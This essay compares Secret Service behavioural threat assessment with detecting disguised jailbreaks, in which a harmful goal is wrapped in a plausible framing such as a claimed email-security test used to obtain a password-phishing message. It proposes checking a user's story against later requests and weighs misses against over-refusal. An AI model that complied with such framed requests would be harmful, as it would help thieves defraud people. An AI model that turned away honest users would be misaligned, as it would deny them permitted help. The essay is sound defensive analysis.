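# Inferring intent from behaviour: threat assessment as a model for detecting disguised jailbreaks

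## What do threat assessment and jailbreak detection have in common?

An investigator with a worrying letter and an AI company with a worrying prompt both need to work out what the writer intends, and the writer's own account may be false. Threat assessment is the practice of identifying, investigating and managing people who may be moving towards an attack on a chosen target. The US Secret Service, which protects the president, pioneered it, and police forces and schools have since adopted it. Jailbreak detection is much newer. A jailbreak is an input written to make an AI model give help that its developers trained it to refuse, and the hardest jailbreaks to catch look like ordinary requests with an ordinary reason attached.

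### Threat assessment

Threat assessment aims to prevent targeted violence, meaning violence that someone plans against a target chosen in advance. The U.S. Secret Service's *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2024), a guide for state and local police, counts assassinations, school attacks, workplace violence and terrorism as targeted violence, whatever the attacker's motive. In an imagined case from the guide, a family tells the police that a relative has become increasingly angry at the boss who fired him, blames the boss for his divorce and talks about having nothing left to lose. He has broken no law, so a detective looking for a crime would have little to do, but a threat assessment unit opens a case anyway. Its staff talk to the man and to people who know him, look at records, judge whether he poses a risk of violence and, if he does, try to turn him away from it. Such units can be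 small. When the Secret Service wrote the guide, the Los Angeles police unit had five detectives handling cases and one officer in charge.

*Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995) distinguishes making a threat from posing one. A person makes a threat by saying they will do harm, and poses a threat if they are on the way to doing it, whether or not they say so. According to the paper, many people who make threats pose none, and some people who pose a threat never make one. An investigator who relies on threatening words will therefore spend time on people who are only venting and overlook some who are dangerous.

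It is better to watch conduct, especially attack-related behaviour, meaning the steps that an attack requires or usually involves, such as choosing a target, getting a weapon or visiting a site. Words still matter, but the target often never hears them. Practitioners call it leakage when someone tells a third party, such as a friend, that they intend to do harm, or writes it in a diary.

### Language models, refusals and jailbreaks

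A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing to predict how a passage continues, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. Such a model can help with many tasks, including criminal ones, so developers also train it to refuse some requests.

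Jailbreak detection cannot work by ruling out whole subjects. People ask about violence because they have read the news, are writing a novel, or are frightened of somebody. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI says its models should refuse to provide instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. They should still discuss violence for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, but leave out operational detail. OpenAI concedes that the line between benign and harmful uses "can be subtle".

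Jailbreaks exploit that gap. Some are easy to spot because they contain strings of characters that nobody would ordinarily type. Others are fluent and plausible throughout. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) analyses the fluent ones by distinguishing a request's goal from its framing. The goal is what the request would obtain for the sender, and the framing is the story, role or stated purpose the sender wraps it in. The paper takes this idea from framing theory, which studies how presentation affects judgement. For example, people react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality", although both figures state the same fact. A disguised jailbreak keeps a harmful goal fixed and varies the framing until the model complies. According to the paper, the considerations for and against helping stay the same, but the new framing changes how much weight each one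 carries.

### The email tester

Suppose a user tells a model that he tests his company's email security and asks it for a message that would persuade staff to reveal their passwords.

Many honest people want help writing fraudulent emails, because companies send mock ones to their own employees to find out who falls for them. A thief who wants the same email in order to steal passwords has every reason to say that it is for a security test too. The two requests are then identical word for word, even though the goals differ.

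The email tester's request is harder to judge than many disguised jailbreaks. When someone asks for a film scene in which a character explains, step by step, how to cheat in an online exam, a careful reader can see past the film because the guide to cheating is there in the text. The email tester's request contains nothing comparable. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) makes the general point that identical wording cannot by itself reveal a difference in hidden intent. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive chatbot safeguards, contains a set of questions that each come with an innocent and a malicious motive. For example, someone asking how to make fire without matches may be preparing for a camping trip or may want to burn evidence of a crime.

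As the conversation continues, the user might ask how to report the results to his managers or how to train the employees who fell for the message. A tester needs that help, while a thief mostly doesn't. If he instead asks for a new version of the message for a bank's customers, the request fits a thief rather than a tester, because testing his own company's email gives him no reason to write to them. He may have an explanation, perhaps that the bank has hired him too, but that is a different story from the one he began with, and somebody could check it.

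The second request counts against him because it doesn't match what he said earlier, even though its wording may be no more alarming than the first's. OpenAI describes the same effect among people who may be planning violence, where a single message can seem harmless but a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, can suggest something worse. In a May 2026 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI added that a later conversation may appear benign to a model that lacks the context of an earlier one. A system that saw only the request about the bank's customers would miss the contradiction with his earlier story.

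### Static features and intent inference

There are two broad ways to look for the thief. One is to rely on static features, which are fixed properties of a person or a text, such as a person's age, a keyword in a prompt, or the prompt's similarity to a known attack. The other is intent inference, which means estimating a person's goal from what they say and do. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) similarly sorts the safety mechanisms of language models into those that work at a literal level and those that work at the level of intent.

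Threat assessors long ago chose to focus on behaviour rather than static features. The U.S. Secret Service holds that attackers fit no particular demographic profile, and it tells units to attend to how a person thinks and behaves. AI developers still use static features because they are quick to check and need few resources. OpenAI uses blocklists and matching against known material alongside more elaborate classifiers. Trained staff review what these systems flag, partly because an automated system may detect a signal of concern without fully capturing the intent behind it.

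The email tester shows the weakness of judging requests by their surface features. A filter that blocks every request combining persuasion with passwords stops both the tester and the thief, and a filter without that rule lets both through. Several developers of defences have therefore tried to make models judge intent. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) instructs the model that screens incoming requests to judge by the real underlying intent rather than by superficial patterns, because malicious and benign requests may share those patterns. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) describes training a model to work out the intent behind an instruction before it answers.

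However, an instruction to infer intent provides no evidence of it. Given only the tester's opening message, even the best possible analyst could only guess, based on how many such requests come from thieves.

### Two ways to be wrong

Threat assessors and jailbreak detectors can both miss a dangerous case or accuse an innocent person, and both errors are serious when the question is violence. Mother Jones (2026) reported that OpenAI banned a user in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence, decided the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police, and learned eight months later that the user had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In the same article, former FBI agent Michael German warned that such monitoring "produces lots of false alarms". VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* raises the same worry, because predicting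 violence is hard even for trained mental health professionals, and the people who review flagged chats are not clinicians.

With jailbreaks, a miss means that the thief gets his message. The opposite error is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which leaves an honest tester without help and may make him feel accused of a crime. Making a detector stricter generally reduces misses but increases over-refusal. How bad this tradeoff is depends on the false-alarm rate, the share of innocent cases that the detector flags, and on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the thing it looks for is present. When nearly everyone who asks is honest, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

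Fein and Vossekuil (1998), in *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations*, a Secret Service guide for police, advise investigators to err on the side of safety because their purpose is to prevent an attack. That is sensible advice for someone guarding a governor, where excess caution may mean interviewing one more harmless man. It is much less clearly right for a system that answers questions from the public all day, where excess caution means turning away large numbers of students, novelists and security staff.

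Both practices allow responses between doing nothing and taking the most drastic step available. A threat assessment unit can keep talking to someone and monitor him, and a model can give part of an answer. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test set that presents the same task in benign, ambiguous and malicious versions, is based on the principle that a model should answer the benign version fully, limit its help with the ambiguous one, and refuse or redirect when a request would directly support harm. For the email tester's first message, limited help might be an explanation of how companies run these exercises and what employees should learn from them, without an email ready to send.

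### The proposal

Fein and Vossekuil gave investigators questions for evaluating a case, including "Is the subject's 'story' consistent with his or her actions?" A proposed jailbreak detector would apply the same question to prompts, conversations and user accounts, checking whether a user's stated purpose matches what the user then does.

For the email tester, this means treating the security test as a claim that may be true or false. The detector would predict what someone running such a test would and would not need, and compare each new request with that prediction. Questions about training the staff would raise confidence in the story, and the turn to the bank's customers would lower it sharply. The disguise would then become evidence, because a user who claims to be testing his own company has given a story that his later requests can contradict, which a user who gives no reason has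 not. The more detailed the story, the more ways later requests can contradict it.

Applying this reasoning about people to prompts is an analogy, and it needs testing before anyone relies on it. The two fields have already had some contact. Mother Jones interviewed five threat assessment leaders in the United States and Canada about people who used chatbots while moving towards violence, and OpenAI has mental health and behavioural experts help it with difficult cases. Both examples concern users who may hurt someone, rather than harmful requests in disguise. *SafeBehavior* (2025) is a jailbreak defence that imitates human reasoning in stages, beginning with an inference about the user's intention, but it is modelled on cognitive science and human decision-making in general rather than on threat assessment.

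The analogy between threat assessment and jailbreak detection probably has limits, because a model has fewer opportunities for corroboration, which means checking a person's account against evidence that does not come from that person. If a man says he was in another city on a certain day, an investigator can ask for the hotel receipt. In a chat, the user supplies both the story and the behaviour, so a model can often test whether he is consistent but only rarely whether he is truthful. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* says that a user's history or other context may offer extra information, but that researchers have yet to evaluate the benefit.

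Scale is another difficulty. Six officers in Los Angeles can study a case for weeks, while ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion queries a day, according to company figures reported in Mother Jones. The thief may also be an adaptive adversary, someone who changes their behaviour after finding out how others are assessing them. If he realises that he gave himself away by leaving the bank's customers out of his story, he will include them next time.

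## How does the Secret Service judge whether a person poses a threat?

The Secret Service explained its method in a 1998 guide for officers in other police forces who might have to protect a mayor, a judge or a governor. Fein and Vossekuil, a psychologist and a senior agent at the agency, wrote the guide soon after finishing a study of 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent person in the United States. Under their method, officers first identify people who might pose a threat, then assess them, and then manage those who do. The agency's 2024 guide keeps that order.

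### Making a threat and posing a threat

Fein and colleagues distinguish between making a threat and posing one. Looking only for people who make threats would miss those who pose a threat without making one.

Their 1995 paper opens with the case of a man who made no threat. In April 1993, a few weeks after an anti-abortion activist murdered a doctor in Florida, protesters gathered outside another doctor's home in Brookline, Massachusetts. When their leader called the murder a tragedy, a young man angrily told her that the killer was a hero. He worried her enough that she mentioned him to a police officer that day. In December 1994 a gunman killed two people and wounded five at two Brookline clinics, and the authorities charged the same man, John Salvi. An officer waiting for a threat would have had nothing to act on in 1993. But many angry people praise killers and never hurt anyone, and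 Salvi's remark looks like a warning mainly because of what came later. It justified asking more questions about him, and threat assessment would have required nothing more at that point.

People make threats for many reasons. Some want help or attention, some are venting, and some hope someone will stop them. Fein and Vossekuil describe a man serving several life sentences for murder who writes to the Governor that he is committed to killing him. He may well be dangerous, but he may also want a transfer to another prison or more status among the inmates. An investigator has to explore those motives before deciding whether the Governor is at risk.

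Investigators still follow up every threat, because making one is usually a crime and a person who is ready to act may take a lack of response as permission.

### Opening a case

A unit can only assess people it has heard of. Some draw attention to themselves by writing to officials or turning up at their offices. Relatives, colleagues or prison staff report others, but only if they recognise that something is wrong and know whom to call. Fein and Vossekuil therefore consider telling the public about the unit part of its job.

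The unit also has to decide which behaviour it wants reported. According to the U.S. Secret Service, the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, automatically sends its analysts any police report that contains an item on a set list. The list includes stalking and direct threats, but also animal cruelty and statements about "a quest for justice".

A list that broad will pick up many harmless people, but the investigator's starting presumption protects them. When the first information shows only an unusual interest in a protected person (someone the unit guards), Fein and Vossekuil tell the investigator to presume that the subject poses no threat and to look for facts that would refute this. Often a short investigation confirms the presumption. The case becomes more serious if the subject has acted on his interest, for instance by going to the target's home. If he has sought or used a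 weapon, the investigator instead presumes that he poses a threat and looks for facts that would refute that.

In one of the guide's examples, a man attends three events in several weeks where the same protected person is speaking. He brings a pistol to the third, and he has no plausible explanation for being at any of them. Before he brought the pistol, an investigator might reasonably have taken him for an enthusiast. Afterwards, the investigator has to rule out an attack by finding a valid reason for him to carry a weapon or to be there. He might, for example, have come straight from a shift as a security guard.

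The starting presumption matters most when investigators find no further evidence. They can then close the case on someone who writes odd letters, but not the case on the man with the pistol, because nobody has explained why he had it.

Weapons deserve different treatment because many people take an odd interest in politicians and celebrities, but few attacks happen without a weapon. Owning a gun would be weak evidence by itself in a country with so many guns. Fein and Vossekuil are most concerned about someone who acquires a weapon around the time he develops an interest in a public figure. They apply the same presumption to anyone who has breached security.

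The U.S. Secret Service now recommends two levels of investigation. A preliminary inquiry may involve interviewing the person who made the report, the subject and someone who knows the subject well, then checking criminal records and public posts online. The unit then either closes the case or begins a full assessment, with more interviews, more records and perhaps a search, and records its reasons either way. It can set aside pranks and anonymous threats from senders it cannot trace, but it keeps them on file in case later information makes them relevant. If there is immediate danger, such as an employee arriving armed at a meeting where he expects to lose his job, the police respond at once and the assessment waits.

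### What investigators try to find out

Once a case is open, Fein and Vossekuil recommend gathering information in five areas: how the subject came to attention, his background and present circumstances, any attack-related behaviour, his motives, and his choice of target.

Asking how a person came to the Secret Service's attention guards against false reports. A jail inmate may sign another inmate's name to a threatening letter to a judge to get him into trouble. A "concerned citizen" who reports that a woman has been insulting the mayor and has just bought a gun may be a disgruntled employee hoping to embarrass her. In such cases the person accused is the victim, and the accuser may be the real threat.

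The background check covers the subject's education, work, relationships, criminal record, mental health and travel. Investigators use it to learn how he has behaved before, to identify people who know him and to help find him again later, not to match him to a profile, a method the Secret Service rejects. They also consider his present circumstances, because some people do extreme things when their lives become unstable. They ask whether he has recently left a job or a marriage, whether he will soon leave a prison or hospital, and whether he seems to be giving up hope.

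Attack-related behaviour is useful to investigators because other people can often see parts of it. An attacker has to choose a target, get a weapon, find out where the target will be and deal with security. A colleague may hear him ask how the Governor's bodyguards work, or a relative may find the Governor's travel plans in his diary. Fein and Vossekuil also tell investigators to look for an interest in past assassins, hints of an attack to friends or family, and visits to places where the target is due to appear. None of these proves that the subject intends an attack, since historians read about assassins and loyal supporters follow politicians from town to town. A visit matters more when the subject had no obvious reason to make it.

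Investigators should not dismiss a motive because it makes no sense, since the person may still act on it. The guide's example is a woman who believes that she is related to a public figure and that he has invited her to move in. Reasoning with her is unlikely to change her mind, and the investigator has to anticipate that she may well set off for his house.

An attacker doesn't need to hate the target either. "I would have voted for him," one would-be attacker told the researchers. Some attackers wanted fame and others wanted the police to kill them, and they could have achieved either by attacking any of many well-guarded politicians. Investigators therefore ask whether the subject has considered other targets. Arthur Bremer first planned to shoot President Nixon and tried to get into position during Nixon's trip to Ottawa. When that failed, he chose George Wallace, the Governor of Alabama,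 instead and shot him in 1972. An investigator who had asked only whether Bremer was a danger to Wallace could have cleared him while he was still following Nixon.

### Why corroboration outranks the interview

Investigators traditionally treated their interview with the subject as a key source of information, and sometimes the main one. Fein and Vossekuil still include the interview because it can show how the subject thinks, produce leads and give him a chance to reconsider what he is doing. They prefer that the investigator do some background research first, then hold the interview in the subject's home, where writings, pictures or weapons may be in plain sight.

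However, they warn against relying too heavily on the interview, because the subject may leave things out, mislead the interviewer or give a different account on another day. Randy Borum of Duke University, Fein and colleagues wrote in a 1999 article that interviews and psychological tests alone may produce information that is partial, inaccurate or irrelevant to the risk of targeted violence. The subject has more control over the interview than over any other source, and somebody planning an attack has a strong reason to hide it.

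An interview can also make things worse, so whether to hold one depends on the facts of the case. Fein and colleagues describe someone who has written a single letter proposing marriage to a celebrity and done nothing else. His interest might fade if nobody responds, but a visit from an investigator might revive it. A suicidal man who has been stalking a former partner might conclude from an interview that he is about to lose his freedom and has to act now. In such a case, investigators may need to increase the target's security or watch the man more closely.

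Corroboration doesn't depend on the subject's honesty. If the man with the pistol says he came straight from his job as a guard, his employer can confirm the shift.

Another person's opinion of the suspect is much less useful. A detective investigating fraud would not ask a suspect's wife whether he would ever pass a bad cheque, and Fein and Vossekuil think that asking a relative whether a suspect is the type to attack the mayor is rarely any more useful. It is better to ask the relative whether he was away last weekend, because somebody else can check the answer.

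The U.S. Secret Service gathers information from each part of a person's life, including family, work, school, the courts and the internet. People behave differently in different company, so a unit that hears only from colleagues may get a misleading picture. If a man's current and previous supervisors describe him very differently, the unit tries to find out what happened in between.

Official records also have gaps. A man who has stalked and harassed women for months may have only one trespassing charge on his police record. A unit that relied on the record alone would badly underestimate the threat he poses, so the Secret Service recommends also speaking to the officers who dealt with him.

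### The two-stage evaluation

Fein and Vossekuil divide the evaluation into two stages. The investigator first examines the information for evidence of behaviour and conditions consistent with a likely attack on a public person. The investigator then determines whether the subject appears to be moving towards an attack and, if so, how quickly.

The two stages can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a man bought a rifle two years ago and began following a mayor, but has since sold the rifle, found a job and stopped going to the mayor's events. His past behaviour is consistent with an attack, yet he seems to be moving away from one. In the 1995 version, Fein and colleagues asked whether the subject was moving "toward or away from an attack". They also suggested thresholds for judging how close he was to attacking, such as breaking a court order, making a will, giving away belongings, or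 saying that he is willing to die or go to prison.

It would be easy to reduce all this to one test, whether the subject's story fits his actions, and the idea of checking a chatbot user's stated purpose against his later requests encourages that. The question does belong to the method, but it is not a stage of the evaluation. Fein and Vossekuil include it in a list of about ten questions that guide the investigator's judgement. The others are, in substance:

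- What motivated the statement or action that brought the subject to attention?
- What has he told other people, or written down, about his intentions?
- Has he shown an interest in assassins, weapons, murders or militant groups?
- Has he harassed or stalked anyone, or engaged in attack-related behaviour?
- Does he have a history of delusions or hallucinations, and has he acted on them?
- Is he organised enough to plan and carry out an attack?
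- Is he desperate or suicidal, or has he recently suffered a loss?
- Do people who know him worry that he will act on his ideas?
- What in his life could make an attack more or less likely?

A dangerous person can tell a consistent story. He may truthfully tell investigators that he hates the Governor, has bought a gun and means to use it. People who are planning no violence may also contradict themselves, because they are lying to the police about affairs, drugs or debts. A contradiction gives the investigator a reason to find out what the subject is hiding, which may be unrelated to violence. The U.S. Secret Service takes a similar view in its newer guide, which lists inconsistency as one of 20 "Assessment Themes", alongside others such as stressors, fixations, planning and access to weapons. The agency says only that inconsistencies *may* indicate an effort to conceal violent intentions.

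### Judgement without a score

Neither guide scores the answers. The U.S. Secret Service tells units not to use its themes as a checklist. Units may sort cases into low, medium and high risk, or use a structured assessment tool, but the Secret Service says it does neither itself.

In their 1999 article, Fein and colleagues explain that attacks in schools and workplaces are so rare that predicting them with high accuracy by formula is close to mathematically impossible. They concede that statistical formulas generally do at least as well as clinical judgement, and that a formula always gives the same result for the same facts.

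That argument is only half convincing, because rarity causes the same trouble for a person using judgement. The investigator's real advantage over a formula is being able to find out more about a particular case. But judgement is less consistent, since two investigators may weigh the same ten answers differently and the guide doesn't specify how much each should count. Fein and Vossekuil try to limit this problem by having investigators consult colleagues and keep a full written record that others can review. At the Secret Service, field agents do the interviews and searches, while headquarters staff coordinate and review every case.

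The agency has also changed how it talks about prediction. In 1998 Fein and Vossekuil described an investigation as at least partly an effort to predict violence, in the conditional sense that a given person would, in certain circumstances, pose a particular risk of attacking a given target. The U.S. Secret Service now says that threat assessment is not prediction, and that units should concentrate on whatever seems to be driving a person towards violence. The change is smaller than it sounds, because a unit still has to decide whether someone poses a risk of violence "at this time", which requires some view of what he might do next. The newer wording makes it clearer that a judgement can go out of date, and the agency expects units to revise theirs when they learn of a new source of stress or a sign of planning.

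### Managing the case

In most investigations, the unit concludes that the subject poses no threat. Otherwise, it warns the target or the people protecting him, and then tries to steer the subject away from an attack. Fein and Vossekuil start from the premise that an attack is in nobody's interest, including the attacker's. In most cases the investigator tells the subject that he is under investigation and that his behaviour has to change, then asks him to cooperate. He might agree to report his travel plans and check in regularly. Many subjects accept this, partly because they want attention and see police officers as important figures in their lives. This approach would be a poor way to handle a member of a militant group, because the investigator may not want to alert him.

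Much of the help a threat assessment unit offers is ordinary. The U.S. Secret Service gives the example of someone who has threatened violence, drinks heavily and has just lost his job, but has a supportive family. The unit might put him in touch with an employment service and an alcohol programme. If a subject has been harassing his neighbours over a land dispute, it might find them a mediator. It may also persuade a subject to store his guns outside his home for a while, or ask a court to remove them where the law allows. A subject who has committed a crime can still be prosecuted, but prison doesn't guarantee the target's safety. Fein and colleagues point out that a prisoner may keep blaming the target for his misfortunes, so the unit may still need to turn his interest away from the target.

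### The baseline and the inmate

An investigator managing a case needs to know whether the subject is really changing. Fein and Vossekuil recommend recording a baseline, a detailed description of his attack-related behaviour and worrying ideas at the time the unit first judged him a threat. The investigator also lists people and organisations to contact at regular intervals. Investigators can then compare later reports with the baseline, even if the subject has moved or a different officer has taken over.

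In one example, an inmate assures an investigator that he has lost interest in the Governor, but the shift commander on his cell block says the inmate watches intently whenever the Governor appears on the news. The commander's account casts doubt on the inmate's claim and on whatever else he has said about his interests and behaviour.

This example applies the question about the subject's story, which someone other than the subject must help answer. From the interview alone, the investigator would have heard a calm and consistent account of a man who had moved on. The commander can contradict that account because he sees the inmate on ordinary days, when there is no investigator to impress, although an inmate who knew that staff were reporting on him might learn to look bored by the news as well. The investigator can also compare the inmate's current behaviour with his baseline. If the record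 shows that he used to write to the Governor every week and has now stopped, he may have changed somewhat even though he still watches the news. If watching the news intently was the original concern, he has hardly changed.

The value of a witness's account depends on what the witness has been able to see. Fein and Vossekuil would rather hear from a mental health worker who deals with a patient often than from a better-qualified doctor who barely knows him.

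### Closing a case

An investigator can close a managed case after explaining why the subject originally seemed to pose a threat, documenting changes in his thinking and behaviour that address those concerns, and describing why he is unlikely to pose a threat in future. Documenting change would be very difficult without a baseline. The investigator also has to connect the change to the original reasons for concern, so a few quiet months would not be enough. In the case of the man with the pistol, the investigator would have to show what had happened to both the weapon and the man's interest in the speaker.

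Fein and colleagues also ask what could happen in the subject's life to put him at risk again, and whether he would have support if it did. Someone whose plans grew out of a divorce might cope well until he loses his job. Fein and Vossekuil suggest ending contact gradually, since some subjects come to depend on it, and keeping the file for at least several years. The U.S. Secret Service allows a unit to check on someone after closing his case, and to resume contact if his old behaviour returns or a major event unsettles him.

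### The method in 2026

According to *How the Secret Service investigates threats before they become attacks*, a July 2026 article on the police news site Police1, the agency first checks a reported threat against its Protective Threat Management System, a database of past and current cases. Investigators look for a match with a known person, group or pattern of behaviour. They then search criminal and intelligence databases, obtain information from social media companies, and talk to people around the subject, including doctors and local police. Local officers may know things about him that aren't in any federal database. Anonymous online threats have made the first step harder, because investigators must identify the subject before they can ask anyone about him.

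Some cases move much faster than the monitoring described in the 1998 guide. Police1 reports that the Secret Service and a county SWAT team arrested someone in Illinois who had posted a video saying that President Trump should be executed. The agency also has an Advanced Threat Interdiction Unit, which can handle threats that need rapid action. Such arrests are more likely to make the news than cases that end after two interviews, so they are a poor guide to how investigators spend most of their time.

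CBS News' *Secret Service warns of sharp rise in threat levels* (2026) reported that threats since January were nearly 40% above the same period a year earlier. ABC News' *'Off the charts'* (2026) reported that officials had handled 10,000 threat-related cases by late July. No agency could follow 10,000 people as closely as the investigator followed the inmate, so much now depends on the first short inquiry, which determines whom investigators can drop.

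## How good is the evidence that behaviour tells more than traits or threats?

The Secret Service's view that behaviour is a better indicator of intent than traits or threats rests largely on the Exceptional Case Study Project, Fein and Vossekuil's study of 83 people. Later research supports parts of this view, but the evidence against using demographic profiles is much stronger than the evidence that anyone can identify future attackers from their behaviour.

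### The 83 attackers and near-attackers

The agency began the project in 1992. According to KUNC's *Fame Through Assassination* (2011), the agency's leaders had been alarmed by a run of incidents that never made the news, and wanted to know more about how the people involved in such incidents behave. Fein and Vossekuil tried to include everyone known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public official or figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996. They found 83 people, involved in 74 incidents. Sixteen belonged to groups and 67 acted alone. The targets ranged from presidents and federal judges to business executives and film stars.

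Forty-three of the 83 people attacked. Fein and Vossekuil called the other 40 "near-lethal approachers", people who seemed to be preparing an attack and might have carried it out if nobody had intervened.

The researchers worked from investigative files, court and medical records, and interviews with some of the subjects. In *Preventing Targeted Violence Against Judicial Officials and Courts*, Vossekuil, Borum and colleagues describe the study's purpose as operational rather than scientific. The researchers wanted facts that an investigator could have found before an attack, such as how the person chose a target or whom he told.

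No single profile fitted the 83. They were aged 16 to 73, and almost half had attended college or graduate school. Few had ever been arrested for a violent crime. Many had been seriously depressed and almost all had a grievance, but the same is true of a great many people who never approach a politician.

Sara Jane Moore, who shot at President Ford in San Francisco in 1975, shows that a profile can miss an attacker. According to Vossekuil and colleagues, the most widely accepted profile of the time described a slightly built man between 20 and 40, born abroad, unemployed, solitary and deluded. Moore was a stocky, American-born woman in her mid-40s who worked full-time as an accountant. She had been married, had a son and had no history of delusions.

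None of the 43 attackers had sent the target a direct threat beforehand, and fewer than a tenth of all 83 had directly threatened either the target or the police. Yet about two-thirds had said or written something that suggested they were considering an attack, usually to family, friends or colleagues, or in a diary. Talking to their friends might therefore have helped an investigator identify many people who would have been missed by reading only the target's mail.

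### What the study leaves open

Fein and Vossekuil studied only people who had attacked or come close. They could therefore work out how often attackers talk about their plans, but not how often people who talk that way go on to attack, which is what an investigator needs to know. Thousands of people may tell a friend that they would like to shoot the president. If nearly all of them do nothing, the remark is weak evidence that someone will attack, even though two-thirds of the attackers made one like it.

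A comparison group would have helped. In *Approaching and Attacking Public Figures*, the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy (2011) suggests using people who approach a public figure in a worrying way but have not written first and mean no harm. If such people had studied maps and asked about bodyguards as often as the attackers did, those behaviours would have been little help to investigators in identifying attackers.

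Another problem is how the researchers chose their sample. They identified near-lethal approachers by behaviour such as getting a weapon and travelling to where they believed the target was, so the finding that near-lethal approachers do these things follows from the definition. They make up almost half the sample, so any figure for attack-related behaviour across all 83 people partly repeats that definition. The findings on age, education and direct threats don't have this problem, because the researchers didn't use those factors to decide whom to include.

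The figure for direct threats also has a weakness, because a study of attackers leaves out anyone who made a threat and gave up the idea after a visit from the police. Police have long followed up threats against politicians, and Fein and Vossekuil accept that a prompt response may have stopped many people who made them. By Meloy's figures, about six of the 83 made a direct threat, and all of these people were near-lethal approachers rather than attackers. We would expect this if police stopped people who made threats before they could attack, but six people are too few to settle the question.

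Mental illness is also less marginal than the study's summary suggests. Fein and Vossekuil concluded that it rarely plays a key role in assassination, but Meloy points out that a mental health professional had evaluated 61% of the subjects and that 43% had a history of delusions. At the time of the incident, 60% of near-lethal approachers were delusional, against 25% of attackers. Delusional people may be less likely to attack once they set out, or they may be easier to notice and stop, but the study can't show which. Meloy does agree with Fein and Vossekuil that, in practice, an investigator learns much more from hearing that a man believes the senator is an alien who must die than from hearing that he has schizophrenia.

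Other samples of attacks on public figures support Fein and Vossekuil's finding about threats, but not all of their other findings. Meloy describes research on 24 attacks on Western European politicians between 1990 and the early 2000s, in which no attacker had directly threatened the victim. Only 46% had shown any warning behaviour, which included handing out leaflets and sending chaotic letters to politicians. The man who murdered the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh in 2003 came across her by chance in a department store and stabbed her minutes later, and investigators found no sign that he had planned it. By contrast, Fein and Vossekuil had found that attacks were almost never impulsive or spontaneous.

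Motives may have changed as well. Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015* describes an attempt to update the project, in which an FBI agent and a colleague examined 56 attacks by 58 people. They found that almost none of the attackers wanted fame, whereas attention or notoriety had been a goal in 38% of the incidents in the original study. The newer researchers had only public information, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, an investigator who learned in 1998 to look for people seeking fame would have been looking for the wrong motive in later attackers.

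### Comparing people who approach with people who don't

Some researchers have made the comparison that Fein and Vossekuil did not, though for a milder outcome. They took people who had sent odd or threatening messages to politicians and celebrities, and asked what distinguished those who later turned up in person. Meloy reviews six such studies from the United States and Europe. People were more likely to approach if they:

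- made no threats
- were not hostile or abusive
- had a serious mental illness
- asked the target for help
- used several means of communication
- contacted the target repeatedly, or wrote to other public figures too

In four of the studies, statistical models classified between 76% and 83% of people correctly. Repeated contact, or contact with several targets, helped in all four. That supports the Secret Service's preference for conduct, since persistence is a behaviour. But serious mental illness is on the list as well, and in a study of people who wrote to the British royal family, grandiosity (an exaggerated sense of one's own importance) alone correctly classified about 74% of those who approached and 73% of those who didn't. Grandiosity is much closer to a trait than to a step towards an attack, even if the researchers inferred it from letters.

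Threats are a better warning sign than one might expect from the slogan about making and posing threats. In five of the studies, between 21% and 41% of those who directly threatened a public figure later approached one. These rates were mostly lower than for people who made no threat, and Meloy complains that some practitioners took this to mean that people who make threats never approach.

This evidence concerns approaches, and most people who approach a public figure do not intend violence. The man who wants the prince to acknowledge him as a brother is a nuisance and perhaps a worry, but predicting that he will visit is different from predicting that he will attack.

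Threats look even more serious outside public life. Meloy describes an Australian study that followed 613 people for ten years after they had threatened to kill someone. Courts convicted 44% of them of further violent offences and 19 people (3%) of homicide. Five of the homicide victims were the people originally threatened. Because the study began with people who had made threats, it can measure how often violence follows a threat, which a study of attackers can't. Most of this research concerns stalking and psychiatric patients, and a man who threatens his former wife knows where she lives and has no bodyguards to get past. The Secret Service's finding about threats applies only to the setting it came from, the protection of famous people.

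### Mass attacks and school attacks

The Secret Service's National Threat Assessment Center has since applied the same approach to violence against ordinary people. Its report *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 173 attacks in the United States from 2016 to 2020, each of which harmed at least three people besides the attacker. The 180 attackers killed 513 people and injured 1,234.

Before the attack, 76% of the attackers had behaved or communicated in ways that worried somebody, and 57% had made somebody fear for their own safety or another person's. The researchers judged that 64% had done something alarming enough to need an immediate response. For about a third of that group (39 attackers), nobody told anyone who could act. These figures are a good reason to encourage people to report what they see, but the researchers found no warning signs for about a quarter of the attackers.

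Even a clear warning may not be enough to prevent an attack. One man had spent a year assaulting his neighbours and firing guns near their homes. They called the police many times and obtained a restraining order that barred him from owning firearms. In November 2017 he killed his wife, then killed four more people and wounded 13 in a rampage that reached an elementary school.

Other signs are harder to interpret. Five attackers had seemed to improve before their attacks. A friend of the man who killed 12 people in a bar in November 2018 had noticed him becoming less angry and more mellow. Investigators who watch for decline could take such a change as a reason to close the case.

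The study still has no comparison group. Its researchers report that 93% of attackers had experienced at least one significant stressor in the previous five years, defined to include divorce, the death of a relative, money trouble, surgery and the loss of a pet. It would be unusual for anyone to go five years without any of these. The agency found at least one of its recurring themes in every attacker's background, but those themes include stressors and access to weapons, so many harmless people would also have at least one.

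The U.S. Secret Service accepts that most people who behave in these ways will never attack anyone. It recommends using the behaviours to decide whom to look into and perhaps help, which requires weaker evidence than predicting violence does. A sign can justify a phone call even if 99 out of 100 people who show it are harmless, as long as the call doesn't hurt them.

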